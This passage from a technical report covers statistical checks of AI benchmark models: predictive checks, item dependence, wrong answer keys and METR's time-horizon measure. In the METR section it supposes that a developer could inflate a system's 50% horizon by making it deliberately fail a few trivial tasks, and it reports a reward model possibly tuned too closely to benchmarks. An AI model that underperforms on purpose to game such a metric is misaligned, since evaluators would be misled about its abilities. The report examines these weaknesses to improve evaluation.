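The covariance did best, partly because its p-values were close to valid. The p-values for χ² lay mostly between 0.3 and 0.7 when the model was correct, so they rarely reached the cutoffs. The χ² statistic carried more information about the fault than its predictive p-values suggest. When Kuhfeld ran the conventional chi-square test at the 5% level, it flagged 83% of the strongly dependent pairs at N = 250, against 47% for a predictive check at the same level.

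A check can flag pairs that are not faulty. With strong dependence and 1,000 test-takers, the conventional test also flagged 32% of pairs from *different* clusters, probably because the extra abilities had distorted the whole fit. When half of the test-takers repeated their first answer on the second item of a pair, none of the study's predictive checks flagged more than about 15% of these pairs, even with 1,000 test-takers. That result is hard to believe, because dependence that strong should be easy to find.

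The test-takers in an AI evaluation are systems, and even 250 is more than the 192 language models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed. If the covariance detects only 30% of mildly dependent pairs with 1,000 test-takers, passing this check on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence that mild dependence is absent.

Detecting other faults requires different statistics. *Posterior Predictive Model Checking of the Hierarchical Rater Model* (Ezike, 2022) tried 13 statistics on simulated tests in which eight raters graded four items, much as several judges might grade an AI system's answers. The fitted model wrongly assumed that all items discriminate equally. Among statistics for the whole test, only the standard deviation of the total score was useful. For single items, the odds ratio and the item-total correlation (the correlation between an item's score and the total score) were powerful.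 The item-total correlation can detect this fault because it rises with an item's discrimination, so a model that assumes equal discrimination predicts correlations that are too similar across items.

### Targeted and all-purpose statistics

A *targeted* statistic measures one feature of the data, so it has power against one kind of fault and little against the rest. An evaluator who doesn't know what might be wrong may prefer a standard set of general statistics. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a set on 200 faulty statistical programs with 14 kinds of error. Its predictive checks always used the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the number of zeros. Together with diagnostics of the fitting algorithm, these checks detected 62% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of correct programs.

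Detection rose to 88% when Xu and colleagues also compared each program's predictive density on held-out data (the probability it gave to observations not used in the fit) with that of the correct program. They treat 88% as an upper bound because an evaluator would not have the correct program. Even with this comparison, the checks detected only 26% of the programs with a wrong link function, the formula that connects the predictors to the expected outcome. These programs often reproduced the mean and spread of the data.

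Predictive density is the most general of these measures, since any error in the model's predictions lowers the expected score. In *AutoStan* (2026), a language-model agent repeatedly revises a statistical program to improve this score alone, with no separate critic. The score can rank candidate models, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough or which feature of the data that model misses.

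### Whether a statistic can tell two models apart

*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) points out that model criticism and model comparison overlap, since checks that reject four models out of five have in effect compared them. Often, though, the checks reject none. Moran, Cunningham and Blei generated data in three clusters and fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters. All four models passed a holdout check that used the log-likelihood as its statistic, even the model with a single cluster, because each could widen its clusters until they covered the data.

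Their *posterior predictive null check* compares the models with each other. The analyst fits model A and a rival model B to the same real data, simulates data from each, and computes a statistic designed for A on both simulated sets. If the statistic has the same distribution in both sets, data from B would pass A's check, so A's pass cannot rule out B. In the example, data from the three-cluster model passed the check for the four-cluster model, but data from the smaller models failed the check for the three-cluster model. An analyst who prefers simple models would therefore choose three clusters, the correct number.

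When neither model is a special case of the other, the analyst checks each model's data against the other model. If both checks pass, the statistics cannot separate the models. If both fail, each model captures something the other misses.

Applied to the 50 tasks, this method would show that the total number of passes barely distinguishes the single-probability model from the beta model. It would also show that the variance separates those two completely but cannot separate the beta model from a two-group model. The comparison cannot establish which model is right, because it uses only simulated data once the models have been fitted. An evaluator can run a similar comparison before collecting results, using assumed parameter values, to find out whether a planned statistic could detect the fault that matters.

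### Statistics proposed by a language model

Choosing a good test statistic takes knowledge of both the statistical model and the subject. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives this task to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The language model sees a description of the dataset and the statistical model's code, but not the data. It writes test statistics as short Python functions, and ordinary code computes a predictive p-value for each one. Since many tests will produce some small p-values by chance, a Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The language model then describes any discrepancy that remains significant.

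In a first demonstration, the statistical model predicted radon levels in houses but left out the floor where each measurement was taken. Of 20 proposed statistics, five were significant at the 1% level, and four of these correctly indicated that the floor was missing from the model. When a language model criticised the predictions directly, without p-values, the revised statistical models often included every available variable, even irrelevant ones.

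Li and colleagues then measured error rates on simulated data from six pairings of models and datasets, with 20 datasets for each pairing and 24 proposed statistics per run. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen cutoff. At every false alarm rate, CriticAL detected more faults than a baseline that used only the mean and the variance. But that baseline is weak. In one pairing, for example, the data had heavy tails and the model was normal, and a normal model fits the mean and variance directly. CriticAL proposed the kurtosis, a measure of tail heaviness, as many statisticians would. The experiment shows that tailored statistics beat the two standard ones, but it doesn't compare the language model with an expert.

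A second language model used the criticisms to revise expert-written models of real datasets. In 82% of cases, the revised model predicted better than the original by more than two standard errors. This figure is probably optimistic, because it counts the best of many revisions and the study used the same data for both criticism and comparison. (The reported percentages are consistent with counts out of 17 or 34, although the study began with 36 pairs of models and datasets.)

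An earlier system, described in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024), gave its critic the data and the predictive means and variances, with no significance test. Later work suggests that unscreened criticism can do harm. In automated searches for machine-learning models, *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found that a small language-model critic made the final result worse than no critic on seven of eight datasets. A critic about nine times as large, tested on six of those datasets, still did worse than no critic on five. These critics guided a search and did not propose test statistics, so they are only loosely comparable to CriticAL, but the paper's remedy is also a screen that validates the critic's feedback.

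CriticAL's direct successor is *auto-psych*, a system by Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) that builds theories of how people judge whether coin flips look random. In each round, a critic agent proposes eight statistics, and a second agent revises the theory in response to those significant at the 0.05 level. Removing this loop made the system notably worse at recovering the right answer in tests where it was known.

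### Choosing a statistic after seeing the results

An analyst who has seen the results of the 50-task evaluation can get a pass by reporting the score or a failure by reporting the variance. Even when the model is correct, 24 independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 71% of the time. Four remedies limit the analyst's freedom to choose among test results, and each has a drawback.

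An analyst can name the statistics in advance. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) offers a reusable set of 17 checks for Bayesian programs, which could serve as a standard list. But a fixed list may miss a fault that nobody expected. CriticAL has a similar problem because its language model chooses statistics without seeing the data. On one dataset of plant measurements, it failed to criticise a model that could predict negative values for quantities that are never negative. An analyst can also name a useless statistic in advance, such as the score itself, so a plan should state the statistic's power to detect the faults that would change the claim.

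Correcting for multiple tests makes false alarms less likely when the model is correct, but it reduces power. It also takes more computing, since a cutoff of 0.05/24, or about 0.002, requires thousands of simulated datasets for an accurate p-value. More seriously, it can help an analyst who wants the model to pass. In the earlier example with ten questions in two phrasings, the check on matching pairs gave p = 0.02. If the analyst adds two irrelevant statistics, the Bonferroni correction raises this to 0.06 and the model passes.

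An analyst with fresh data can search freely for statistics in one dataset and test the chosen ones in another. *auto-psych* recruits 40 new participants for each of its three rounds, and Prystawski and colleagues also refitted the winning theories to data from runs that had not produced them, with similar results. For a benchmark, fresh data may mean writing new tasks or setting aside half of the existing ones. With 25 of the 50 tasks, the variance would still be about ten standard deviations too high for the single-probability model, but the subtler difference between the beta model and the truth would shrink from 1.6 standard deviations to 1.1.

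Finally, the evaluator can let someone who wants the model to fail choose the statistics. This is the most direct protection against an undeserved pass, provided this opponent is competent and has access to the model's code. But nearly every evaluation model is wrong somewhere, so with enough data a good opponent can always produce a failure. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on how large an error would matter.

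A check can build in such a limit. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) accepts a model on a given statistic if more than 97.5% of simulated values fall within 0.05 of the real one, rejects it if fewer than 2.5% do, and otherwise leaves the question undecided. With too little data, this rule gives no verdict, whereas a p-value would probably have passed the model. The rule therefore needs a larger sample. In the 50-task example, only about 85% of the scores simulated from the single-probability model fall within five points of 60%, so the check would be undecided even on the score. Passing would take nearly 1,000 attempts instead of 400.

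## Checking the statistical models behind benchmark scores

The model of the 50 tasks failed because it gave every task the same success probability. Item response models let that probability vary by task, but they usually assume that repeated attempts at a task are independent, that results on different tasks are independent once ability is known, that a single ability explains the results, and that more capable systems do better on every task. Researchers have tested all four assumptions on real benchmarks.

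### Independent attempts

Evaluators often run a system several times on each item. The Rasch model gives a system the same chance of success on every attempt at an item, so the number of successes in n attempts should follow a binomial distribution. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) compared this model with a beta-binomial version on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool-using agents.

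The beta-binomial version adds one parameter, the concentration κ. If the Rasch part predicts a success probability p, each combination of system and item draws its own probability from a beta distribution with parameters κp and κ(1 − p). When κ is large, these probabilities stay close to p and the model is nearly binomial. The variance of the number of successes is

np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)),

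where 1/(κ + 1) is the correlation between two attempts at the same item. If κ = 3, the correlation is 0.25, and ten attempts reveal as much about p as three independent ones. Even an unlimited number of attempts is worth only κ + 1, or four.

Buran and Čadek found that the beta-binomial version fitted markedly better on both benchmarks and that standard approaches substantially underestimate uncertainty. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995. The simpler model is therefore adequate for ranking systems, but its error bars are too narrow to show whether one system really beats the next. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, also found stable rankings when they compared 20 systems on four mathematics benchmarks with up to 80 attempts per question. Most statistical methods agreed closely with a Bayesian average.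 The mean Kendall correlation was about 0.93, so two rankings disagreed on roughly 7 of the 190 pairs of systems. Such agreement shows that the choice of statistical method has little effect on the order, but it doesn't show that the order would be the same on new questions.

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) report in *HoF-Bench* how much the extra parameter improved the fit on a security benchmark. They ran ten language models, with and without a generated briefing on the code, four times each on 95 known software vulnerabilities. They measured fit by expected log predictive density (ELPD), the sum of the log probabilities that a statistical model gives to observations left out of the fit. The table shows how far each statistical model fell short of the best one, with standard errors in brackets.

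| Item response model | ELPD shortfall, binomial version | ELPD shortfall, beta-binomial version |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 155 (21) | none (best model) |
| 2PL | 110 (21) | 6 (6) |

Letting discrimination vary between items improves the binomial model by about 45 units but does nothing for the beta-binomial one. The discriminations in the binomial 2PL were probably absorbing overdispersion, and an evaluator who read them as properties of the items would have been misled. (Simecek and colleagues write that a smaller κ makes attempts agree *less* than independent coin flips would. The formula implies that they agree more, as the paper itself concludes from the table.)

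The security-benchmark and mathematics results both come from researchers linked to one company, AISLE, and the two papers share authors. But Luettgau and colleagues reached the same conclusion on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a system either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, and a beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one.

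Overdispersion can occur even if no attempt affects another. In the beta-binomial model, attempts are independent given the system's own probability of success on that item, but the Rasch model mispredicts that probability. For example, a system might be better at geometry than its overall ability suggests. Attempts can also be dependent, for instance if a server fails during all ten. The counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an evaluator can spread the attempts over several sessions and check whether results vary more between sessions than within them.

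### Independent items

Benchmark items often come in clusters, such as questions about one passage or variants of one attack. If clusters have m items each and results within a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the score is larger than for independent items by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If benchmark items come in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the variance of the average score is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the items were independent. The standard error is therefore √2.2, or about 1.5, times as large. A benchmark of 500 such items is as precise as one with about 227 independent items. If a system scores 80%, the standard error is 2.7 points instead of 1.8.

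The correction applies to claims about new items of the same kind, but it can be unnecessary for the score on a fixed benchmark. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) proves that a random subset of dependent items can still predict the full benchmark score well, because whatever the items have in common affects both scores equally. For the same reason, an evaluator who compares the score on a random subset with the score on the rest is unlikely to notice the dependence, so the evaluator has to know or guess which items belong together.

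*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, 2024) found non-random correlations between systems' results on different prompts. The explanations included prompts with similar meanings and weaknesses that the systems share. Accounting for the correlations could change the rankings on major benchmarks. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues looked for clusters in the prompts themselves. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for strongly clustered ones. The statistic ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 on 15 sets of prompts, which shows that the prompts cluster in meaning. Testing whether the results also cluster requires the systems' answers.

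Llewellyn and colleagues' evaluation model groups similar prompts into clusters, treats the number of clusters as unknown, and gives all prompts in a cluster the same success probability. The overall score is the equally weighted average over clusters. They tested the model on two small language models and four sets of attack prompts, with 25 runs per combination. In cross-validation, its mean absolute error was 4% to 73% lower than that of models that ignored the clusters, and its expected log predictive density (ELPD) was 20 to 450 units higher. They estimate that conventional methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

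With the paper's main embedding, the corrected error bars were narrower than the conventional ones in all eight combinations of language model and prompt set, although such a correction would be expected to widen them. In one case, the conventional interval for the success rate was 0.22 to 0.40 and the new one was 0.24 to 0.28. This is probably because the statistical model averages over the clusters in the benchmark and leaves out the uncertainty about which clusters were included. The narrow intervals therefore describe accuracy on the benchmark, not robustness to new kinds of attack. Weighting clusters equally also changes what the score measures. In the same case, the score fell from 0.31 to 0.26, partly because large clusters no longer dominated it. The assumption that each cluster has one success probability remains untested, but a predictive check on the variation within clusters could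 test it.

### One ability

A *dimensionality* check estimates how many abilities are needed to explain the correlations between items. Any correlation that remains after accounting for those abilities is *local dependence*. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides which abilities each item may depend on, estimates the strength of each link, and calculates the correlations this structure implies. The RMSEA statistic measures how far the implied correlations are from the observed ones. By a common rule of thumb, values below about 0.06 indicate a good fit.

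*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six statistical model structures on results from more than 4,000 systems on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. It also tested how well each structure predicted held-out answers, using the AUC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a wrong one.

| Abilities in the model | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
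|---|---|---|
| One per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One per benchmark, driven by a general ability | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One per benchmark, freely correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General ability plus uncorrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure with the best RMSEA is one of the worst at predicting answers, probably because it is flexible enough to fit accidental correlations. A structure with uncorrelated abilities predicts individual answers very well but doesn't account for the tendency of systems that do well on one benchmark to do well on others. An evaluator who looked at only one of these columns could accept a structure with a serious fault.

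Local dependence remained under all six structures, including those with a good RMSEA. A single index for the whole benchmark can't show where this dependence is, so Hardy and colleagues also computed *modification indices*. Each one tests whether the fit would improve if the model allowed an extra correlation between two particular items. If the fixed structure is right, the index follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a large value identifies a pair whose correlation the abilities don't fully explain. The full benchmarks have too many items to fit at once, so the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of items and combined the results.

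When a benchmark measures several abilities, its overall ranking depends on how many items happen to test each one. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their eight safety benchmarks with three abilities; a single factor fitted them poorly.

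The systems tested in these analyses are not independent either. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base systems, and Hardy and colleagues warn that this makes results look more precise than they are. An evaluator can reduce the problem by leaving out systems whose answers are nearly the same.

### Items on which stronger systems do worse

*Monotonicity* means the chance of success on an item never falls as ability rises. The 2PL assumes this whenever discrimination is positive. An item with a wrong answer key can violate it, because stronger systems are more likely to give the right answer, which is then scored as wrong.

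Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, test each item separately. They order six systems by overall performance and run each one 20 times. Suppose that the systems, from weakest to strongest, solve an item 4, 8, 16, 5, 17 and 19 times. The closest sequence that never falls replaces 16 and 5 with their average, 10.5. The test statistic measures how much likelihood this costs:

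D = 2T Σᵢ [ cᵢ ln(cᵢ/c̃ᵢ) + (1 − cᵢ) ln((1 − cᵢ)/(1 − c̃ᵢ)) ],

where T is the number of runs, cᵢ is the observed success rate of system i and c̃ᵢ is its rate in the adjusted sequence. Here D is about 12.8. If all six systems were equally able, so that reversals were common by chance, a value this large would still occur only about 1% of the time. The method flags items for review at the 5% level.

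Across three sets of reference systems, Hu and colleagues' check flagged 4% to 8% of the items in MATH, 27% to 32% in MMLU and 48% to 58% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate was 4% with one family of systems and 28% with a mixture of families. The items were the same both times, so many of the flags must reflect differences between the systems' strengths rather than faulty items. An analyst who wants a benchmark to look sound could therefore easily lower the rate by choosing systems from one family. Hu and colleagues stress that a flag calls for review and doesn't confirm a defect.

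Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked specifically for wrong answer keys, using 114 systems and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their four-parameter model adds a floor c and a ceiling d to the 2PL:

P(matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The ceiling, d, is the probability that an extremely able system's answer matches the answer key. The check fits each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flags the item if d = 0 fits better. With d = 0, the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises.

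This flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving aside those with no clear answer, 95% had a wrong key. A simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten best systems gave answers that differ from the key, reached 91.5% on the same measure. These percentages rely on labels from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong language models, rather than on human inspection. Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand mainly to describe the recurring errors. The flagged items are those where strong systems' answers differ from the key, and the labels record whether strong systems judged the key to be wrong, so some agreement between the two is inevitable.

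Deleting the flagged items raises the scores of the systems that disagreed with their answer keys. This makes the benchmark more accurate if the keys are wrong, but if the strongest systems share a misconception, it removes the evidence of that misconception. A human expert who doesn't know how the systems answered would be a better judge of the flagged items.

The flagged items can also provide evidence about how a system was developed. One reward model, a system trained to score other systems' answers, agreed with 78% of the answer keys detected as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have trained on data that overlap with the benchmarks, or its developers may have optimised it too closely for those benchmarks. Land and Bikel say that it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from the answers alone.

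### What HiBayES assumes and checks

Hierarchical models such as HiBayES also make an assumption about how groups of items vary. In the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to coding and reasoning questions, the model assumes that all questions in a domain have the same success rate, and that the domains' rates, expressed as log-odds, come from a common normal distribution. No check could establish that this distribution is normal when there are only two domains.

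Luettgau and colleagues mainly check whether the fitting algorithm worked. The algorithm draws samples from the posterior in several chains. The researchers look for numerical failures, compare the chains using the R̂ statistic, which should be close to 1, estimate how many independent draws the samples are equivalent to, and inspect plots of the chains. A badly wrong model can pass all of these checks because they test whether the samples represent the model's posterior, not whether the model fits the data. The workflow also includes prior and posterior predictive checks, but the paper reports no results from either.

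Both would have been informative here. The standard deviation between domains has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which favors very similar domains. The actual success rates, 0.47 and 0.84, differ by 1.8 in log-odds. Under the prior, a gap this large has a probability of less than one in a million. The prior barely affects the estimates for the two domains, which are based on thousands of answers. But it strongly affects the error bar for overall performance, because two domains provide little information about how much domains vary in general.

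A posterior predictive check would have found a problem within the coding domain, which combines 1,000 questions from the DS-1000 benchmark with 257 from MBPP. In a later example that separates the benchmarks, the system's estimated success rate on DS-1000 is between 0.34 and 0.40, which implies a rate of roughly 0.86 on MBPP. If all coding questions had the same success rate, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.035 between the benchmarks, but the estimated gap is about 0.5. The coding estimate of 0.47 therefore mostly reflects DS-1000, while weighting the benchmarks equally would give about 0.6. The hierarchical model corrects the same kind of imbalance between domains. The paper presents the first model as a simplified illustration, and the later one includes the benchmarks.

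### Better than a rival, but still wrong

Most of the studies in this section report *relative fit*, which is whether one model predicts the data better than another. *Absolute fit* is whether data simulated from a model resemble the real data. A model can predict better than every model it is compared with and still have poor absolute fit, because the other models may have the same flaw.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks in 20 clusters of five, and a system attempts each task ten times. The tasks in a cluster share a success probability, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across clusters. An analyst who doesn't know about the clusters compares a binomial model with a beta-binomial one. The beta-binomial model fits better by about 108 units of log-likelihood and exactly matches the distribution of results on individual tasks. Its standard error for the overall score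 is 3.2 points, twice the binomial model's 1.6. But the correct standard error for new tasks drawn in the same way is 6.6 points, because both models treat the tasks as independent.

A posterior predictive check on the variance of the 20 cluster averages would reveal the fault, which comparing the two models does not show. The beta-binomial model predicts a variance of 0.020, but the real value is about 0.087, roughly ten standard deviations higher.

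In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to fit the four-parameter model to answers from 12 systems on 41,871 items, and relied on relative fit to check it. Their method predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% or less for conventional ways of fitting the same model. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the fitted curves have the right shape, and twelve answers per item are very few for estimating four parameters.

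Better relative fit also doesn't establish that a model ranks systems correctly. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the length of each system's written reasoning to an item response model. The new model predicted answers better than the ordinary one and ranked the systems differently. Its better predictions are a reason to prefer its ranking, but both models assume that answers are independent given the systems' abilities and the items' properties. If that assumption is wrong, both rankings may give extra weight to groups of similar items. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which fits mixtures of beta distributions to small evaluations, lists the same assumption among its limitations. It also notes that BIC may not be the best criterion for choosing between its mixtures.

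There seems to be no published count of how many AI evaluations report a check of absolute fit. Luettgau and colleagues say that most evaluation reports give no measure of uncertainty, but they don't give a count. Land and Bikel checked their fitted model against answers that were not used to fit it. The model predicted these answers well overall, and the remaining errors were concentrated in the parts of the benchmarks where the most answer keys were wrong.

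## A case in detail: METR's time-horizon model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by its *50% time horizon*, which its researchers proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the time humans typically take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. METR publishes its code and much of its data, so its staff and outsiders have been able to test how much the number depends on the evaluation model.

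### Two parameters per system

The suite that METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They belong to about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as a task's length, t. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid timings, so METR relies on an expert's estimate of their length.

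Each system attempts each task several times. In a review of its modelling assumptions from March 2026, METR gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/P − 1)^(1/β).

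The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If h is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when β = 1 but only 30 minutes when β = 0.5.

The formula resembles the 2PL, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR bases the difficulty on human times instead of estimating it from the systems' answers, and the slope varies by system rather than by item. The model therefore gives a system the same chance of success on any two tasks of the same length.

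GPT-5's success rate clearly varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, describes GPT-5's attempts at tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the time-horizon model predicts a success rate near one half on these tasks. GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third of them and failed every attempt on another third. If attempts were independent and each had a one-half probability of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result on only 3% of tasks.

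This is a severe failure of absolute fit, but it does less damage than one might expect. METR's error bars don't rely on independent attempts, because they come from a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the model each time. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the success curve can be right even though the independence assumption is certainly wrong. The misfit mainly affects what a reader may conclude about individual tasks. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

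### Why better results can lower the horizon

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code subtracted a penalty based on β² from the log-likelihood when fitting each curve. Statisticians often use this technique, called regularization, to prevent extreme estimates, but here it was a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong systems succeed on most of the suite, so their 50% point lies near the long end, and flattening the curve moves that point toward even longer tasks. For weak systems, it moves the point toward shorter tasks. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

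METR doesn't say that a check of fit found this error. A comparison on held-out tasks would probably have missed it, because the model predicted results on such tasks about equally well with and without the penalty.

A plot of predicted against actual success rates did reveal another problem. The logistic curve approaches 100% very quickly as tasks get shorter, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. These failures have a large effect on the fit, because failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a task at 50%. Fitting therefore produces a shallower curve, which avoids these large losses.

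To measure the effect, METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, to count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

The two horizons move in opposite directions because the curve became steeper. METR's figures imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The old and new curves cross at a task length of five or six hours, where both predict a success rate of about 60%. The new curve is lower for tasks longer than this, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length, and higher for shorter tasks, so it falls to 80% at a longer one. Results on very long tasks would limit how far the 50% point could move, but the suite had no tasks over 30 hours. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell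 substantially, probably because it was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

With only two parameters, the model can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. In an earlier discussion of the method's limits, METR noted that better performance on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. A developer could, in principle, lengthen its system's 50% horizon by making the system fail a few one-minute tasks. This would shorten the 80% horizon, which would be a clue to the manipulation, but genuine failures on easy tasks have the same effect.

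### Holding out whole families

METR tried eleven other ways to fit the curve, including a 99.5% ceiling on success, curves with thicker tails, and smoothers that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable alternatives varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. METR used *leave-one-family-out validation* to compare how well the alternatives predicted results. For each system and task family, it refitted the model without that system's attempts at any task in the family, then predicted the missing results. It scored the predictions by squared error and log-likelihood.

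METR held out whole families because tasks within a family can be very similar. If it had held out one task at a time, a system's results on the rest of the family would have revealed much about its result on the held-out task. A flexible curve could then have scored well by fitting the quirks of a family instead of the general effect of task length. For a similar reason, METR weights each task in proportion to 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 tasks has the same total weight as four unrelated tasks.

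The best predictor on both scores was a logistic model with a shared slope for all systems. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than useful information. Based on METR's percentages, using a shared slope lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the headline figure. In Nguyen and Fithian's own cross-validation, a shared slope also beat METR's original model on 11 of 12 scores.

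Other assumptions can still be wrong when all systems share a slope. Nguyen and Fithian also replaced ln t with a flexible curve, shared by all systems, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. On this curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had tried a separate flexible curve for each system, which did not improve predictions, but a shared curve can use data from all 26 systems.

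Their fuller model also allows for differences between families and for overdispersion between attempts. They found that it improved most clearly on the common-slope model in and around the flat region, where a plot of GPT-4o's actual success rates also shows the misfit. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, since neither their models nor METR's use release dates to estimate horizons. But a tenfold increase in horizon doesn't represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

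### Which tasks, and how long they really take

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. When METR left these tasks out, most systems' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of them, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed it.

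Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Simple checks for memorised RE-Bench material found nothing, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that involve optimising a program. METR therefore suspects that the fall mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate a real strength in optimisation from exposure to the tasks, because leaving out RE-Bench removes the evidence of both.

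Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be too high, since tasks with upward errors are more likely to rank among the longest. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest systems. Checking success rates can't reveal the bias, because a curve can predict success well from recorded lengths even if they are wrong. METR found the noise in the lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with times recorded later.

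To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to lengths without noise. The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours. METR's percentages imply the values in the "recorded lengths" column.

| Curve | All tasks, recorded lengths | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
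| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The adjusted values differ much less between curves, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from noise in the task lengths. But the adjustment is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A cruder correction, which caps every task length at eight hours, lowers recent horizons by only 10–15%.

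All these values lie within METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval reflects the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, but not errors in the time-horizon model or the task lengths. Most of the corrections lower the headline figure, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

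Changing the suite can also change the trend. When METR (2026) introduced the 228-task version, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the horizon now measured a slightly different quantity.

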